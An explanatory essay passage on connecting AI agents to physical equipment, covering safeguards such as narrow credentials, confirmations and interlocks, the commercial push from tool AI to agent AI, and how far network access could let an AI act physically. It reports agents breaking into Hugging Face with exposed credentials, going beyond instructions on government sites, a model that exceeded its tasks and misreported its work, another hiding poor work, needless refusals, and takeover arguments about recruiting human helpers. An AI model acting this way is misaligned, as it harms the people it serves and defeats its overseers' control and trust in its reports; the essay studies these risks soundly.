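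What the agent can do depends on which functions the manufacturer has put online. A heating account may control every radiator in a house. A car's app can often unlock the doors or warm the seats, but usually can't steer the car on a road. The comparison with a robot is limited, because these devices have millions of owners and no common controls. Schneier himself wrote that the system would not have a single mind.

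Factories, waterworks and power stations use *operational technology*, computer systems that monitor and control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, describes these systems in layers. In a factory's steam plant, the bottom layer contains the pressure sensor and the valve. A small computer in the next layer opens and closes the valve to keep the pressure steady. The higher layers are, in order, the screens operators use to supervise the process, the systems for the whole site, and the company's office network.

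Companies typically use language models on the office network, where they might study pressure records and suggest when to replace a pump. If that network can also send commands to the plant, an agent that is permitted only to read the records might be able to open a valve. CISA therefore recommends that the plant push its data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the plant. If the link is one-way, the system can only read the data, which is all it is permitted to do.

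The same guidance states that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment, because they can invent information. It also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The guidance is not legally binding. Some of the danger comes from people rather than AI. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from a security organisation for water companies, warns that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems.

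### Reversible actions

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier situation with reasonable effort and expense before the action has effects they can't undo. The definition includes a time limit because many actions are reversible only for a while. If an agent switches off the heating, someone can turn it back on an hour later, but after a week of frost the pipes may have burst. Similarly, someone can relock a door that an agent has unlocked, but that doesn't undo a burglary that happened in the meantime.

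Before OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, it counted the agent's reversible and irreversible mistakes. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the model made 13 harmful or annoying errors in 100 typical tasks. The user could undo eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food delivery, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. The reminder was only an entry on a computer, but someone who relied on it could have missed a dose.

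Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a much larger study of what agents actually do. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by the agents of Anthropic's customers. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it.

| Claude's judgement | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
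| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the calls, so they tested Claude's judgement on internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported one when there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit. The study also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. For example, one of the riskier groups of calls involved moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, but the data don't show whether any container moved.

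At 0.8% of tool calls, irreversible actions are rare, and Anthropic's example, an email to a customer, is usually harmless. But 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in this sample, and it would be 8 million in a billion calls. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call is also higher than 0.8%, because a task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of 50-call tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%). In reality they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so some agents make them often and others never do.

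The study also judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several reversible steps. For example, lowering the heating by one degree a day can eventually lead to a burst pipe. Nearly half of the calls came from software development, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work, so the share of irreversible calls may rise as agents spread to other fields.

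Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, however, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

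Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. This is persuasive for software, where a user can stop the agent and undo its last change, but less so for an action that takes effect at once and can't be undone, because the user would be too late to stop it.

### Ordinary limits and what they cost

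Deployers can limit an agent in several ways that don't depend on its good judgement. For the caretaker's boiler, they might look like this:

| Limit | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | A password for one boiler that expires after a day | Work to set up each job, and the agent gets stuck if it needs anything else |
| Confirmation | The caretaker approves any change of more than 3 degrees | The agent waits until the caretaker answers |
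| Limit in the device | The boiler's controller rejects settings above 70 °C | Someone has to reconfigure the controller for a legitimate exception |
| Mechanical interlock | A heat-sensitive switch cuts off the burner if the water overheats | Extra hardware, and a visit to reset it |
| Emergency stop | A button on the wall cuts the power | No heating until someone restarts the boiler |

**Narrow credentials** would stop the agent from turning off the heating in other flats, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection. The agent could still do harm with the access it has, such as by overheating the one boiler it controls. A capable agent may also find other credentials. During the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet.

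Asking users to confirm an action lets them catch a mistake before it takes effect. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's errors by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports rates of 91% overall and 100% for financial transactions for ChatGPT agent, a later product. OpenAI considers the overall figure an underestimate.

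In both products, OpenAI trained the model to recognise when an action needs approval, so the safeguard partly depends on the system it is meant to check. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A harness can enforce their decisions easily for a dedicated function such as `order_part`, but much less easily for clicks on a screen.

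For sensitive websites such as email, both products add a "watch mode" that pauses the agent when the user stops paying attention. This removes much of the benefit of having an agent, since the user can't do something else while it works. Caution also leads to needless refusals, which Operator avoided only 55% of the time in OpenAI's test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. Because such safeguards make the agent less useful, companies have a commercial reason to loosen them as users come to trust the product.

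**Limits enforced in a device** apply to every command, whether it comes from an agent, the caretaker or a thief with a stolen password. The limits in Anthropic's hardware standard work similarly, although they are in the driver. If the agent can change the maximum temperature through the same account it uses to set the temperature, the limit will stop a careless mistake but not a determined attempt to exceed it. A command within the limits can still do harm, such as turning the boiler off during a frost.

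**Mechanical interlocks** are physical parts of a machine that prevent a dangerous combination of conditions. For example, the door switches on a microwave oven cut the power when someone opens the door. Interlocks involve no software, so they protect equally well against a simple program and a very capable model. But an engineer has to anticipate each hazard and build a part for it, and no mechanical part can detect that an agent has ordered the wrong valve or sent a false message to the caretaker.

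**Emergency stops** protect against hazards nobody anticipated, if someone notices in time and is close enough to press the button. They work badly when stopping is dangerous, as with a humanoid robot that falls over without power or a chemical process that needs constant cooling. CISA therefore recommends failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people when the AI system fails. Staff then have to be able to run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that they may lose this skill if they rely on AI.

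## Why developers connect their systems: the commercial argument

Keeping staff who can run a plant by hand costs money, and so do most other limits on a connected system. An owner could avoid much of the danger by connecting the system to nothing, but would then get little from it. Some writers on AI safety conclude that commercial pressure will push developers to connect their systems to more and more of the world. Their argument has four premises:

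1. An AI system that affects nothing is worth nothing to its owner.
2. A system that acts earns more than one that only advises.
3. Developers who connect their systems will win customers from those who don't.
4. Developers follow these incentives even when they see the risk.

If all four are true, even a developer who worries about the dangers will keep adding connections.

### Is an isolated AI useless?

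Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on their book's website. Someone could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then be safe but useless, because a system that can't affect the world can't help cure a disease.

Suppose the developer instead lets the AI talk to one person, Alice, and hopes to get new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what people could invent, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Alice is now the AI's arms and legs. Their point is that the developer benefits only if Alice acts on what the AI tells her, and the AI can do harm in the same way. Readers often take this as a claim that a clever AI could manipulate her, which Yudkowsky and Soares also believe, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

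The first premise is hard to dispute if taken literally, but it gives no reason to connect a system to anything except a reader, because an answer that someone reads and uses is already an effect. People will pay for answers alone. OpenAI began selling a $20-a-month subscription to ChatGPT in February 2023, several weeks before it announced the first plugins.

Some researchers want powerful AI to stay close to this arrangement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to explain observations instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists choose experiments and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause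 harm, so that other software could block the action.

Even a forecast can affect the world, since some people may vote differently if they believe a prediction about an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system predict as if it did not exist or had no influence. A second copy of the system could withhold answers that might do harm.

A Scientist AI would still need an Alice to carry out its experiments. Unlike the AI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, it is meant to have no goals of its own, and so no reason to hide anything harmful in its advice. That advantage depends on whether researchers can make a very capable system without goals, and the Scientist AI is so far a research plan.

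How well Alice can check what she receives also matters. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however the AI found it. But Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine built by aliens who want to trick you.

Developers can also choose something between full access and complete isolation. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to limit an agent, such as giving it knowledge of only one field, restricting what it can do, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. An agent that can only read a building's temperatures can still tell the caretaker which radiators are faulty, which may be most of what the caretaker wanted. Letting it control the boilers too would add much more risk and less value than the temperature readings did.

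Yudkowsky and Soares write that once you let an AI affect the world, "you lose the safety in the process". That claim is too strong for the agent that reads temperatures, but more plausible for systems that can find their own way around a limit, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The second premise is the subject of an older debate between supporters of *tool AI*, which only informs or advises people, and those who expect *agent AI*, which acts by itself. ("Tool" here does not mean a function that a model calls.) Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, used Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Programmers can usually separate these two steps, so Karnofsky thought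 that even a very advanced AI could stop after the first, and that such an AI would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people don't want directions, they want to be at their destination. A tool also leaves a person in the process, and the person is slow. If the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a task takes, and better AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

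1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so the firm can never become more than twice as fast while the overseer stays. Similarly, suppose an agent takes a minute to prepare an order for radiator valves and a caretaker takes a minute to approve it. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, the caretaker accounts for 99% of the remaining time. Each improvement in the AI therefore increases the incentive to remove the caretaker.

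People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players choose their moves with the help of chess programs. At first the human players added a lot, but according to Gwern, from about 2007 their mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to look at, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern argues that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful should never do worse than a tool, because it can choose not to act.

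That condition is hard to meet, as Operator's mistakes in OpenAI's tests showed. Whether it pays to let an agent act alone depends on what its errors cost. Suppose skipping approval saves the caretaker £2 of time per order, and one order in 100 contains a mistake the caretaker would have caught. If a wrong valve costs £50 to replace, mistakes cost an average of 50p per order, and the caretaker should let the agent order by itself. If the agent is instead draining the heating system, with the same error rate, and a mistake causes £5,000 of water damage, mistakes cost an average of £50 per job, and approval is worth the £2.

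The second premise is therefore more convincing for some tasks than for others. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

A computer scientist who replied to Gwern agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but saw tools and agents as specialised for different work. The scientist argued that nearly all the intelligence of a model such as GPT-3.5 comes from training a very large network to predict text, which took 99.9% of the computing power, and that a little further training turned the network into a chatbot. That percentage is out of date, because developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. But if the scientist is broadly right, the commercial argument is stronger, because the expensive part is the same for a tool and an agent. A company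 that already has a chatbot can add a harness and some tools at little extra cost.

*Tools want to become agents*, an online post, describes how a tool AI might recommend its own conversion into an agent. One commenter on the post suggested that people may instead make a tool more of an agent a little at a time, because each step seems like a good idea. OpenAI's products developed in much this way, from the read-only WebGPT to plugins and then to ChatGPT agent.

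### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, estimates what agents could add to an entire economy. It compares two scenarios for the years 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can replace any worker, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 they can also help create more agents.

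In both worlds, output depends on capital, labour and the level of technology. Only people count as labour in Tool World. AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive, so technology advances faster, but it doesn't directly help anyone else to work faster. In Agent World, the amount of labour is

human workers + ω × AI agents

where ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches a floor. Agents also do research, which speeds up technology further.

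Nobody knows the true values of many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values from wide ranges:

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World's on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's in one passage, and as three times and nearly four times larger in others.

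Over 20 years, an advantage of 3.8 points a year compounds to an economy about 2.1 times as large (1.038²⁰), and the median advantage of 2.6 points compounds to one only about 1.7 times as large. The average across runs is higher, at 3.6, because compounding gives a few very fast runs a large influence. For example, if Agent World had no advantage in one run and an advantage of 7.6 points in another, its average advantage would be 3.8 points. It would end up the same size in the first run and 4.3 times as large in the second, an average of about 2.7. In some of Sytsma's 1,000 runs it ended up several orders of magnitude larger, and a single run in which it was 1,000 times as large would add 1 to the overall average.

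The model also assumes slow growth in Tool World by tying that growth to the size of the human population, which is why Sytsma calls the lower growth "unsurprising". The number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run best predicts the gap between the two worlds, but the study has no direct evidence for this factor and uses a range from 0.00001 to 0.01. The model also assumes that the agents in Agent World are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. Even with these assumptions, Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other unmodelled benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on society's aversion to risk.

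These results are little help in estimating what a developer would earn, because the study measures national output and a company collects only a small part of that. The study's two worlds also don't correspond to connected and unconnected AI. For example, an AI system that plans and runs a milling job after a machinist approves it is connected to a powerful machine but still assists a person.

### What agents earn

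Company accounts are better evidence for the second premise. Anthropic concentrated early on models that write code. According to *Anthropic's IPO* in Daily Sabah, the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, widely available in May 2025. By July its revenue was running at more than $200 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). In December the company put the rate at over $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) reports $2.5 billion and a 54% share of the business coding market.

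None of these sources shows what share of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion, a rate of about $46 billion a year. PitchBook's figure for Claude Code would be only about 5% of that, so it is probably out of date. It also leaves out agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, such as Cursor, a direct competitor of Claude Code. Cursor's annualized revenue rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025.

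The way customers pay also encourages Anthropic to sell agents. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each *token*, a short piece of text that the model reads or produces. A chatbot that explains how to fix a program may use a few hundred tokens, while an agent that reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again may use many thousands. Anthropic therefore earns much more from the agent if the customer thinks the job is worth the price.

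Higher revenue hasn't always meant profit, because running models is expensive. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

These figures are good evidence that customers will pay for agents that act on software, but weaker evidence that connecting a model to a mill or a robot would be as profitable. A programmer can test an agent's code before using it and go back to an earlier version if it fails, whereas a milling mistake can permanently ruin a block of titanium.

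### Slow returns and slow adoption

A customer who spends a lot on AI may still get little back. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the researchers found no significant effect on pay or hours. But these were mostly chatbots that gave advice, so the result doesn't show that agents would also bring little benefit.

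The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because organisations need time to change how they work. They compare AI to electric motors, which took decades to make factories much more productive, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slowest where a mistake could injure someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in control for business reasons, because an AI system that often makes mistakes isn't worth deploying.

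Software companies seem to be moving faster than this. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before. But its growth is slowing. By Understanding AI's figures, its revenue rose 147% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 45% between the second and third, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code and similar products may be close to saturation, although a 45% rise in three months would be exceptional for almost any other company.

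Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits physical equipment better. Most industrial robots still follow fixed scripts, and few public tools for agents are meant for factories or power plants. An owner who wants an agent to run a production line has to install sensors, write drivers, satisfy safety inspectors and perhaps stop production while engineers test the agent. A better model shortens only some of this work.

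### Would a cautious developer lose customers?

The third premise is hard to test because all the large AI companies sell agents. No major developer kept to a plain chatbot, so we have no such company's sales to compare with the others'. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says that companies make AI more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it, and quotes announcements from 2025, including one in which Microsoft spoke of an "age of AI agents". These announcements show what the companies hoped to sell, but not whether a company without agents would have lost customers.

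There is some evidence that customers switch easily. vc.ru reported that in July 2025 some Cursor users moved to competitors after the company quietly limited their usage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI. Customers who leave over usage limits or a disappointing model would probably also leave a company that took away its agents.

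A model developer also can't keep its model unconnected just by not building an agent. Cursor and many smaller companies write their own harnesses around other companies' models. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop selling access to software companies or forbid them to add tools, and either would cost it revenue from customers who pay by the token.

Caution might attract some customers, especially hospitals, banks and factories, where mistakes are expensive. Anthropic tells investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also calls the returns on its safety spending unclear.

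### Acting despite the risk

Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows that the company knows about the risk. It lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The first is that Anthropic's models have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for, and may do so again. Another, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, is that more autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention. Anthropic's actions are better evidence of its priorities than this list, which is partly legal protection, since investors can sue over dangers that a company didn't disclose.

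The filing says that revenue depends on new models and that staying at the frontier involves continuous, overlapping releases. In September, Anthropic released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Wang and Soni also report that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the business professor David Hsu says that Anthropic is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

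Anthropic's contracts make it harder for the company to slow down. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, at about $900 billion, and Daily Sabah notes that the company must pay for many of these whether it uses the capacity or not. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money. A company that must pay for computing power even if it sits unused has a strong reason to sell products that use it.

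Developers also connect models to their own systems. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can do more and more of the research for their successors. Models doing this research need to run code on the company's computers, so a developer may want to connect its models even if it never sells an agent.

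Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a common explanation for why companies that want to slow down keep going. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, though both would prefer to stop together. Anthropic, for example, can win customers by continuing if OpenAI pauses, and loses customers by pausing if OpenAI continues. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies therefore signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. Lockwood quotes Amodei as writing that the commercial race will make it harder to concentrate on the risks of autonomous AI, and that only legislation can solve this.

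### When developers held back

In 2026, OpenAI showed that a company can restrict its own systems without waiting for others to do the same, at least for a while. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run in a more limited way, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it again. OpenAI says that its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to SecurityWeek, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks for models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

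In late September OpenAI paused training again after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case the agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

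A few days later OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes tests in which the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and didn't accurately report what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

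Anthropic has also held back. The Indian Express reports that it delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns.

These cases rule out the strongest form of the fourth premise, that developers always choose the next release over safety. They are weaker evidence that developers will give up much money for safety. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have bothered customers too, since few people want a coding agent that goes beyond its task and misreports its work. The company was also under heavy public scrutiny after the break-in.

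OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers to Anthropic immediately after its first pauses. These fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, according to thezvi. Any losses would come later, because a pause in training affects future models more than those already on sale. Customers may also have been slow to react because Anthropic's own models had problems at the time.

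Liability could change the incentives if it is large enough. Suppose adding a connection to a product earns the developer $10 million and carries a 1% chance of an incident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society would be better off without the connection. If courts make the developer pay for all of the damage, it has good reason to leave the connection out. If it pays only a tenth, its expected cost is $5 million and it still expects a profit.

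Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, so liability already has some influence. It also warns investors that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry. The consequences of one developer's carelessness would therefore fall partly on its rivals.

### Developers, equipment makers and customers

The four premises are about developers, but connecting an AI system to equipment also takes the cooperation of the equipment's maker and its owner. Each has different things to gain and lose:

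| | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | More use of its models | Lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost trust |
| Equipment maker | Sales to customers who want agents to run their machines | Blame for accidents, and customers who can switch to rival machines more easily |
| Customer | Less labour, faster work, longer operating hours | Spoiled samples, broken machines and injured staff |

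A developer that charges by the token benefits from almost any new connection, including one to equipment it doesn't make, because every instrument an agent can operate gives customers another reason to buy access to a model. This probably helps explain why Anthropic published MCP as an open standard and plans to do the same with the Model Hardware Standard, even though it earns nothing directly from the drivers.

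Makers of laboratory instruments have mixed incentives to adopt a shared standard for connecting their products. A company whose plate reader works only with its own software can expect repeat business, because a laboratory that changes brand has to write new software to connect the replacement. A shared standard makes switching easier. But a laboratory that wants AI agents to run its experiments may refuse to buy a reader that the agents can't operate. A manufacturer with a small share of the market has less repeat business to protect and more to gain from a shared standard.

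Customers make the final decision, since no developer can operate a boiler that its owner hasn't put online. They also suffer much of the damage when something goes wrong. Many are cautious and limit how long their agents run before a person steps in. But people who live or work near the equipment can get hurt without having any say. For example, a building's owner saves money by replacing the night caretaker with an agent, but a mistake by the agent could leave the tenants without heat overnight.

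### Motives other than profit

Some people connect AI to equipment for reasons that have little to do with sales. The Model Hardware Standard, for example, began with a researcher's method for managing microscopes. Bengio and colleagues oppose the race to build agents but want AI to speed up science, especially in healthcare. Anthropic's founders say in a letter to investors that they started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. The letter is weak evidence of motive because it helps sell shares, but at least some people at the company probably believe it.

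Governments have strategic motives. Condon reports that President Trump and China's leader agreed to share information about AI dangers, but that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it wanted to keep its lead. Gwern points to military drones, where operators who wait for human approval may lose to those who don't. These pressures would remain even if laws removed the profit from selling agents.

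Accessibility is another reason to let an AI system act. Some people can't use a mouse, read a small screen or grip a radiator valve, so advice that requires these actions doesn't help them. An agent that fills in a form or a thermostat that takes spoken requests lets them do tasks they would otherwise have to ask someone else to do.

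## How much of the physical world network access can reach

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that lacking a body does little to limit an AI with direct internet access. They write that such an AI can do "anything a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer", and that it could get physical help by paying people, tricking them or simply asking. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison.

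### The remote-worker argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A capable AI can do any work that a person can do from a computer.
2. People who work only from computers can get very large physical projects done.
3. An AI would have, or could get, everything else that these people rely on.

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AI much more intelligent than people, so the failures of current models don't refute their argument. Those failures do show how far current systems are from meeting the first premise.

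The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and 3D models. Human judges compare each AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test launched less than a year earlier. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, which could finish hours of coding in minutes but failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down a piece of music. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, its 3D model was crude, and it covered this up by using an image generator to make the picture.

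Newer models also fall short. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

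The first premise is therefore false today, but a sixfold improvement in under a year suggests it may soon be true. The freelance projects also test only part of remote work, because each ends with a set of files. Managing a building site remotely also involves dealing with people, deliveries and bad weather.

Network access can reach much of the physical world today. Managers, for example, oversee mines and shipping fleets from offices. But Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little. An AI's reach depends on a society in which people rent computers anonymously and deal online with others they have never met.

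### What a remote manager has besides a connection

Suppose the manager of a heating company works from home and never visits a customer. The company is registered, so it can sign contracts, hold a bank account and buy insurance. The fitters know that a court can make the company pay their wages. They also want the radiators to work, so if the manager orders the wrong valve, one of them will probably notice and call the manager.

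An AI that starts alone has none of this. Even Luna's shop in San Francisco relied on Andon Labs for its lease and wages. The comparison with crime bosses who give orders from prison has the same weakness, because they usually built their organisations before they were jailed, and the members know who is giving the orders.

A willing human helper could supply much of what network access lacks, for example by registering a company and opening its bank account. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. The model had only flattered users and had not tried to recruit anyone. Demanding a product's return takes much less effort than working for an AI for months, but an AI in contact with millions of people might need only a few who would do more. However, any helper could change their mind, or the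 police could question them.

Another reply is that many copies of an AI could work at once. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still come to outnumber them and command more resources. In the heating company, copies could answer every customer immediately and compare every supplier's prices, but they would not add any fitters. If five fitters each install two radiators a day, a thousand copies of the manager might plan better routes, but the fitters would still install only a few more than ten a day.

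### Three sizes of effect

Whether network access is enough depends on the size of the effect:

| Effect | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One physical event | The heating goes off in a building | One channel that works once |
| A lasting operation | A heating company | Money, premises, suppliers, and workers or robots that keep turning up |
| Production without people | Mines, power plants and factories that maintain and copy themselves | Machines for every step, including repairs |

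**A single event** is the easiest physical effect for an AI to cause, and agents can already cause one through an ordinary thermostat account. Such an event can still be serious. A heating system needs its fuel supply, pump, boiler and controls all to work, so a fault in any of them can leave the building cold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the same point about whole economies. He argues that tasks AI can't do will delay its economic gains, but that damage to one link in a chain can be very costly because every link matters. An AI could therefore become able to do great harm before it can run a factory.

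A lasting physical operation has to keep working every day. Suppliers want payment, machines break, and staff, landlords and banks have many chances to withdraw. Its address, electricity bill and regular deliveries also make it easy for officials to notice, and they can stop it. Governments can also act against the AI system itself. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government has already restricted access to one system in use, Claude Fable 5, when the Remote Labor Index team had evaluated it on only 218 of the index's 240 projects.

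That case involved a known company that obeyed the law, so it is weaker evidence about a system running on computers that nobody has identified. Even when people can see an operation, they have to want to stop it. If a heating company does good work and pays its taxes, most of its neighbours will have no reason to object, even if they know an AI runs it.

### One hour of thinking, three days of testing

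Larger projects also take time, and faster thinking removes only part of it, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose an agent designing a quieter pump for the heating system thinks about each design for one hour, and a workshop then takes three days to make and test the pump. Making the thinking instant would cut each round from 73 hours to 72, or by about 1%.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for results can limit a very fast thinker, but argue that a better thinker needs fewer and shorter tests.

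An agent can sometimes find the answer in existing data. It can also run many rough tests at once, use a simulation, or build something that will work whichever of its guesses is right.

Suppose the agent needs to test 20 pump designs, one after another. With ten workshops it could test ten at a time, but it could no longer learn from each pump before designing the next, so it might need 40 designs. It could instead simulate the first 19, at a minute each, and have a workshop make only the last.

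| How the agent tests | Total time with an hour of thinking per design | Total time with instant thinking | Time saved by instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 designs, one at a time | 60 days 20 hours | 60 days | 1% |
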